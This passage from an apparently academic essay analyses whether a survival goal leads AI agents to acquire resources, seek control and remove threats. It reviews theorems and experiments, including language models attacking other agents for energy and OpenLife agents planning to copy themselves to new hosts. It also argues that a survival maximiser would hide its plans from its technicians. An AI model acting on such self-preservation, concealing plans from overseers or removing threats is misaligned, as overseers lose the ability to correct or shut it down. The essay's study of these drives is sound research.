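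Appealing to probability deals with metamorphosis, but it does not supply a criterion of survival. The most probable history of any person over 200 years includes her death, so probability can't separate the histories in which she survives from the rest.

On Nave's own account, we can follow an organism through time because its organisation at each stage enables the processes that produce its organisation at the next. The organisation has no fixed form, but this relation between stages stays the same. A decision theorist can use the relation to define a survival goal, by assigning 1 to every history in which it has held throughout and 0 to the others. The theorist doesn't need to list these histories in advance, just as a chess player can recognise checkmate without having listed every position. Nave's objection therefore rules out defining survival by a fixed set of states, but it doesn't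 rule out a survival goal.

### Where the agent ends

Some researchers have tried to derive self-preservation without writing survival into an agent's objective. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) examines one such attempt, the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the variety of its future actions and states. Entropy measures this variety and is highest when many possibilities are equally likely. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions gets log 4, about 1.39, at each step, while a dead agent has no choice of action and gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing evenly for ever is worth about 13.9, so the agent avoids death in order to keep having actions to choose from.

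Kiefer objects that this works only because the models treat death as a single unchanging state. When a real animal dies, the boundary between it and its environment breaks down, and its molecules can be in many more arrangements. Suppose a living body moves evenly among 8 arrangements and its remains among 1,000. At each step, the living agent gets 1.39 for its actions and 2.08 (log 8) for its states, a total of 3.47, while its remains get 6.91 (log 1,000). Kiefer concludes that death ought to attract such agents unless the model distinguishes agent from environment from the start.

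The modeller could count only the variety of actions, as in some of the experiments that Kiefer discusses. Death then scores 0 again. But the modeller must first decide which events are the agent's actions. The molecules drifting away from a dead animal move in many ways, but their movements don't add to the score because the modeller hasn't counted them as anyone's actions.

An agent with a survival goal needs some way of picking itself out from everything else before it can assign a value to its own existence. A programmer can identify a planning program by giving it a file name, but a bacterium's own metabolism produces its boundary. Theorists of self-production can therefore argue that self-maintenance can't consist in pursuing a survival objective, because that objective presupposes the self that self-maintenance produces.

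This is a good argument about where selves come from, but it doesn't show that a self-produced system can't later acquire survival as an objective. A company's founders aren't following company policy when they register it, but the company can later adopt a policy of staying in business. Similarly, a cell whose metabolism had already given it a boundary could come to represent that boundary and evaluate its options by whether they preserve it.

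An agent that represents its own boundary might also be able to redraw it. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) points out that a system capable of deep self-modification could edit the tests that determine whether its later states count as continuations of it. The planning program has no reason to change its criterion so that every running computer counts as itself, because it would gain nothing by its present criterion. But an agent that judged each future by the criterion it would hold by then could get a perfect score by adopting one that counts every stone as itself. A bacterium cannot make this mistake, because it has no criterion to edit and its survival depends on physical conditions such as an intact membrane.

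## Which further drives follow from a norm of persistence

A survival maximiser already has self-preservation as its goal, but the argument for instrumental convergence might still be a reason to expect it to gather resources, learn about its surroundings, improve its reasoning and remove threats. Whether it also protects its goals depends on what has to continue for it to survive.

A survival goal covers less than people usually mean by self-preservation. An agent that values only its own existence cares about damage only when it threatens that existence. It would give up a limb or delete half its memories for a slightly better chance of surviving, as long as what remained still counted as the same agent.

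### Having a use for something and pursuing it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis. The first is that certain things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad adds that arguments for catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

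Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that cares only about its own persistence would rob the bank if that improved its chance of survival. It would forgo something useful only if getting it were too dangerous to itself.

### Unknown goals and a known one

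Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about what we can predict of an agent's behaviour when we know its environment but not its goal. For example, suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or carry on to one of two rooms and stay there. The three outcomes can be given rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in six orders, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future carries on. With more rooms, it carries on in a larger share of the orders. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of futures by turning away and only one by going on, so turning away is best under most ways of rewarding the game's states.

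Turner and colleagues write that "survival is power-seeking relative to dying". They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one number. A robot that can choose between two permanent rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers.

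The theorems hold for most, but not all, ways of distributing rewards over states. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would accumulate resources, but the theorems do not prove this.

If an agent's goal is to survive, it follows without any theorem that the agent avoids shutdown. Theorems about what most reward functions favour are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour, because it values options only when they protect it. Suppose one road leads to a sealed bunker and another to a city, and nothing in either place can kill the agent. Most reward functions favour the city because it offers more places to end up. A survival maximiser is indifferent, since it survives either way, but if the city carried even a 0.1 per cent risk of death, the agent would go to the bunker.

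*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. It also finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. We know a survival maximiser's final goal, so we can rank its options directly by how likely it is to survive under each.

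Gallow also asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He proves that for any two options, such desires are just as likely to favour the first as the second. Biases appear only when the agent has more than two options or faces a series of choices. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving desires and making choices that lead to more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement.

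He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards later choices is not a bias towards staying alive. At each stage, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play and run a one-in-six risk of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, while a great many begin by playing. If an agent has random desires, and chooses a whole plan and sticks to it, it is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

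A survival maximiser would never play, because the safe option keeps it alive for certain, while one round gives it an 83 per cent chance of surviving and two rounds give it 69 per cent. Gallow found no bias towards survival, but his result is about agents whose goals we don't know, and it treats their desires as a random draw. It doesn't apply to a survival maximiser, which values all the futures in which it exists equally and all the others less. Desires picked at random would practically never have that pattern.

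Gallow's caution about the other drives does apply to a survival maximiser. He says that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A survival maximiser also has to weigh what it would gain against what it would give up, but it measures both by their effect on its chances of survival.

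### How much a survival maximiser would acquire

Suppose an agent wants to last 100 periods and has a hazard of 1 per cent per period. Before the first period, it can acquire resources as many times as it likes. Each acquisition halves its hazard, perhaps by paying for a thicker wall or a spare battery, but carries a 5 per cent risk of killing it. After n acquisitions, its overall chance of survival is

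0.95ⁿ × (1 − 0.01/2ⁿ)¹⁰⁰.

| Acquisitions | Hazard afterwards | Chance of surviving the acquisitions | Chance of then lasting 100 periods | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.950 | 0.606 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.903 | 0.779 | 0.703 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.857 | 0.882 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 0.063% | 0.815 | 0.939 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.774 | 0.969 | 0.750 |

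A survival maximiser stops at four, and an agent content with a 0.70 chance of survival stops at two. An agent that only corrects present deviations acquires nothing in advance because nothing is wrong with it yet, even though it will probably die before the 100 periods end.

The maximiser would accept a fifth acquisition if somebody gave it one, since that would raise its chance of lasting from 0.939 to 0.969. It does not pursue the fifth because the 5 per cent risk of doing so would lower that chance by more than the acquisition would raise it. The largest risk it would accept falls quickly, from almost 40 per cent for the first acquisition to 22 per cent for the second, 12 for the third, 6 for the fourth and 3 for the fifth.

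The appetite grows when the agent has longer to survive or when acquiring becomes safer:

| Periods to survive | Risk per acquisition | Best number of acquisitions | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 5% | 4 | 0.765 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7 | 0.646 |
| 100 | 1% | 6 | 0.927 |
| 100 | 10% | 3 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 40% | 0 | 0.366 |

If acquiring resources carries a 5 per cent risk, an agent with ten periods to survive does best to leave them alone. Beyond that, each doubling of the horizon adds only about one acquisition. If acquiring carries no risk, the agent never has a reason to stop, however small the improvement, so it will take more than an agent that has to fight for resources. This case should worry people most, and whether it arises depends on the agent's power relative to everything that could resist it.

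The number of acquisitions also depends on the form of the survival goal. Halving the hazard doubles the agent's average lifetime, which starts at 100 periods. If the agent maximises its expected time alive with no horizon and no discounting, each acquisition multiplies that expectation by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so there is no best number at which to stop. A plan to make 20 acquisitions gives the agent only a 36 per cent chance of surviving them all, but an expected lifetime of about 38 million periods, and adding one more would nearly double that. An agent that always makes one more acquisition is certain to die in the attempt. Discounting restores a limit, so that the agent stops at four acquisitions with a discount factor of 0.99 and makes none with a factor of 0.9.

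The assumption that each acquisition halves the whole hazard is generous. If half of the original hazard came from something that no resource could reduce, such as an earthquake, the agent with 100 periods to survive would stop at three acquisitions. A large store might also attract thieves, so acquiring more could raise the hazard.

### Knowledge, reasoning and threats

Information helps an agent survive only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges. One is safe, the other has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random gives it a 90 per cent chance of getting across. If inspecting both bridges would identify the safe one, the agent should do it as long as the inspection carries a risk below 10 per cent. If there is also a safe ferry, inspecting the bridges doesn't improve the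 agent's chance of survival. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent might inspect them anyway, because it values learning for its own sake.

A survival maximiser is therefore curious about dangers it may have to face and indifferent to most other things. But it may not know which facts will matter. An agent that expects to live for a very long time in a changing world has some reason to study subjects with no obvious bearing on its safety, as long as studying them takes few resources.

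Better reasoning helps in the same way, but it also carries risks. Suppose the planning program can spend another hour comparing data centres, while its old server has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in that hour. It should keep searching if that would raise its chance of running in a year from 95 to 96 per cent, but stop and move if the next hour would add only 0.05 percentage points. More drastic improvements bring other risks. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily predict what it will choose after enhancing its own cognition, and rewriting its own code might not count as surviving.

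Removing threats looks like the most dangerous of these drives, since other agents can be threats. Suppose a rival accounts for 0.4 points of the 1 per cent hazard. Removing the rival would raise the agent's chance of lasting 100 periods from 0.366 to 0.548, so the agent would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent of being destroyed in the attempt. But suppose the rival also repairs the agent, and losing these repairs would add 0.5 points to the agent's hazard from breakdowns. Removing the rival would then raise the total hazard to 1.1 per cent and lower the agent's chance of lasting to 0.331, so the agent does better to leave the rival alone.

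The planning program is in this position with the technicians who keep its server running. They might one day switch it off, but without them it would soon lose power. As long as it depends on them, it has a reason to make itself useful to them or to hide its plans from them. If it found another way to get electricity and repairs, it would lose its reason to leave them alone, and its goal would not give it another one.

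### What the argument needs besides a norm

A norm of persistence isn't enough to produce any of these drives. In the acquisition example, the agent also needs foresight, because it gives something up to acquire resources before anything has gone wrong. It needs a model of the threats it faces and of how resources would help against them. It also has to rank its options by how likely it is to persist under each, or it would see no reason to go from two acquisitions to four.

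An agent with foresight can still misjudge the threats it faces. If it believed its hazard was 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would acquire nothing, because halving such a small hazard for 100 periods would not be worth a 5 per cent risk. A learner like AIXI, which grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives, could easily make this mistake. An agent that exaggerated its hazard would acquire too much.

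Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell has none of the three abilities, so we can't use the argument to predict what it will store. Simple organisms can still build up reserves. Many bacteria store energy-rich compounds when food is plentiful, and squirrels bury nuts before winter. They could do this by following rules that natural selection favoured, without calculating anything about their own survival. But an agent that follows such a rule gathers only what the rule covers. A squirrel that has never seen a winter may bury nuts, but it won't gather tools to build a warmer nest, whereas a survival maximiser would if tools helped.

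The decision theorists are therefore right about agents with all three abilities, but they exaggerate if they suggest that such agents must have unlimited appetites.

### From staying alive to seeking control

Some researchers who start from self-maintenance nevertheless expect it to lead to a drive for control. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) begin with two facts about physical agents. Such an agent is part of its environment, so events there can damage its senses, its limbs and the process by which it chooses. It is also mortal: unless it acts, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover. They conclude that it must have a drive to maintain itself, which they compare to Spinoza's striving and to autopoiesis.

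They then argue that such an agent should seek empowerment to keep itself going for as long as possible in a world full of surprises. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, an agent that can bring about any of 8 distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A dead agent has none because it can't affect anything. They argue that more empowerment generally means a better chance of avoiding death, and that an agent needs a detailed causal model of itself and the world to keep its empowerment high over long periods.

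The step from staying alive to maximising control is the weakest in this argument. Death reduces empowerment to zero, but the agent with the most empowerment isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose a climber on a ridge can reach 16 different places, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment, while a climber in a hut can reach only two, which gives her 1 bit. If the ridge has loose rock, the climber in the hut is safer. An agent whose final goal was control rather than survival would still leave the hut for the ridge.

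The argument is more convincing for an agent that cannot tell what will threaten it. The hut protects the agent from known dangers such as falling, but an avalanche might bury the hut, and then an agent with more ways to respond would do better. Control is a reasonable hedge when the agent's model of its threats is poor, but as the model improves, the agent needs less control and can prepare for particular dangers.

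Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect mortal agents to care for others, for two reasons. First, agents who cooperate can often reach more futures than agents who fight. This makes helping others a means to survival, so an agent that valued only persistence would stop helping a companion who was no longer useful. Second, an agent might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. It would then have a reason to protect the partner even at some risk to its own body, because the partner's survival would be part of its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study these possibilities with reinforcement learning, but the argument is still theoretical.

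### Evidence from agents that can run out of money or energy

Researchers have studied several kinds of agents that stop when a budget or energy store runs out. In most cases the agent had goals besides survival, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent whose sole goal is to persist.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps. Rewards and losses change its budget, and it has to stop if the budget reaches zero. Survival matters to this agent only as a means, because it earns nothing after it stops. The prospect of future rewards makes it more careful. But it can never lose more than it has, which makes it less careful, because a loss larger than its budget is no worse for it than one that just empties the budget.

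In their example, an AI assistant has one more answer to give to a user whose goodwill is at 10 points. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant has only 10 points to lose, so for it the averages are 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one. It therefore gives the extreme answer, even though the user would bear the rest of the loss.

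Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each effect is stronger. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it tends to be cautious if it has a long time to play and reckless if it has little. They also tested five language models on a coin game. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an average final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver, but with ten rounds it is better to start with silver.

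Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. Two models without this ability chose silver in both. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt asked for a fast, intuitive answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not present this as a statistical result, but it separates the goal of surviving from the goal of maximising returns. A survival maximiser would choose silver however many rounds remained, because silver can never bankrupt it. The models that reasoned best behaved least like survival maximisers, which was correct because the prompt told them to maximise their returns.

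By contrast, people playing a similar game leaned towards survival. In *Survival Versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), the economist Ryan Oprea had participants withdraw earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random. A participant whose reserve ran out went bankrupt and could earn no more. Participants moved towards the most profitable policy when it also made survival likely, but when it carried a high risk of bankruptcy, they persistently kept more cash than it called for.

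Oprea designed the game so that ordinary risk aversion would not explain the hoarding, and attributed the hoarding to a bias towards survival. Participants earned money from what they withdrew, not from staying solvent, so survival was meant to matter only as a means. They seem to have valued it somewhat for its own sake. They may also have been following a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where bankruptcy usually means losing more than future earnings. Either way, this is the clearest evidence among these studies that concern for survival leads to hoarding, and it comes from people who also had other goals.

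In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents compete for food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt described these rules and the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing other agents to take theirs, but did not give survival as a goal.

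In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt also contained the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and one of six with it. Six trials per condition are too few to be confident about the size of the change.

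In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence of survival instincts that the models absorbed from human writing. But a model's results on the two tests often conflict, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved as if survival were its only goal. Gemini attacked another agent for energy in half its trials, yet always walked into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude usually avoided the poison, yet gave its energy away when both agents were starving.

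The rules of this world made survival a constraint, and the experiment doesn't show whether any model also had it as a goal. An agent that refuses to cross poison may value its life, or it may reason that a dead agent can't bring back treasure. One sentence about a game changed how some models behaved, which suggests that they were continuing the kind of story the prompt seemed to describe. A fixed final goal of surviving inside the simulation should not depend on whether someone calls it a game.

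In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents long-term memories, internet access and budgets, and treated running out of money as death. The software they started from included a clause instructing agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power. In late April, the researchers removed this clause and instead described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Survival was therefore close to an assigned final goal, and the budget also made it a constraint.

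Over about twelve weeks, the agents became much more active on their own initiative, though the researchers made several other changes in that time and can't say how much the new prompt contributed. Some of what the agents did fits the drives on Omohundro's list. They began to record how far they trusted each contact, and they devised a way to move an encrypted copy of an agent to a new host if the group agreed that its old host had died. But none earned enough to support itself. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents going. The first income any agent earned independently was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays.

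Masumori and colleagues observed no resource capture and no attempts to escape containment. This is weak evidence that such agents lack these drives, because people monitored the agents and could halt them, most ways to earn money required websites built for humans that the agents couldn't use, and their allowance removed much of the pressure to earn. The agents also did not pursue persistence alone. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, which an agent that cared only about persisting would have done only if it expected the music to help it last.
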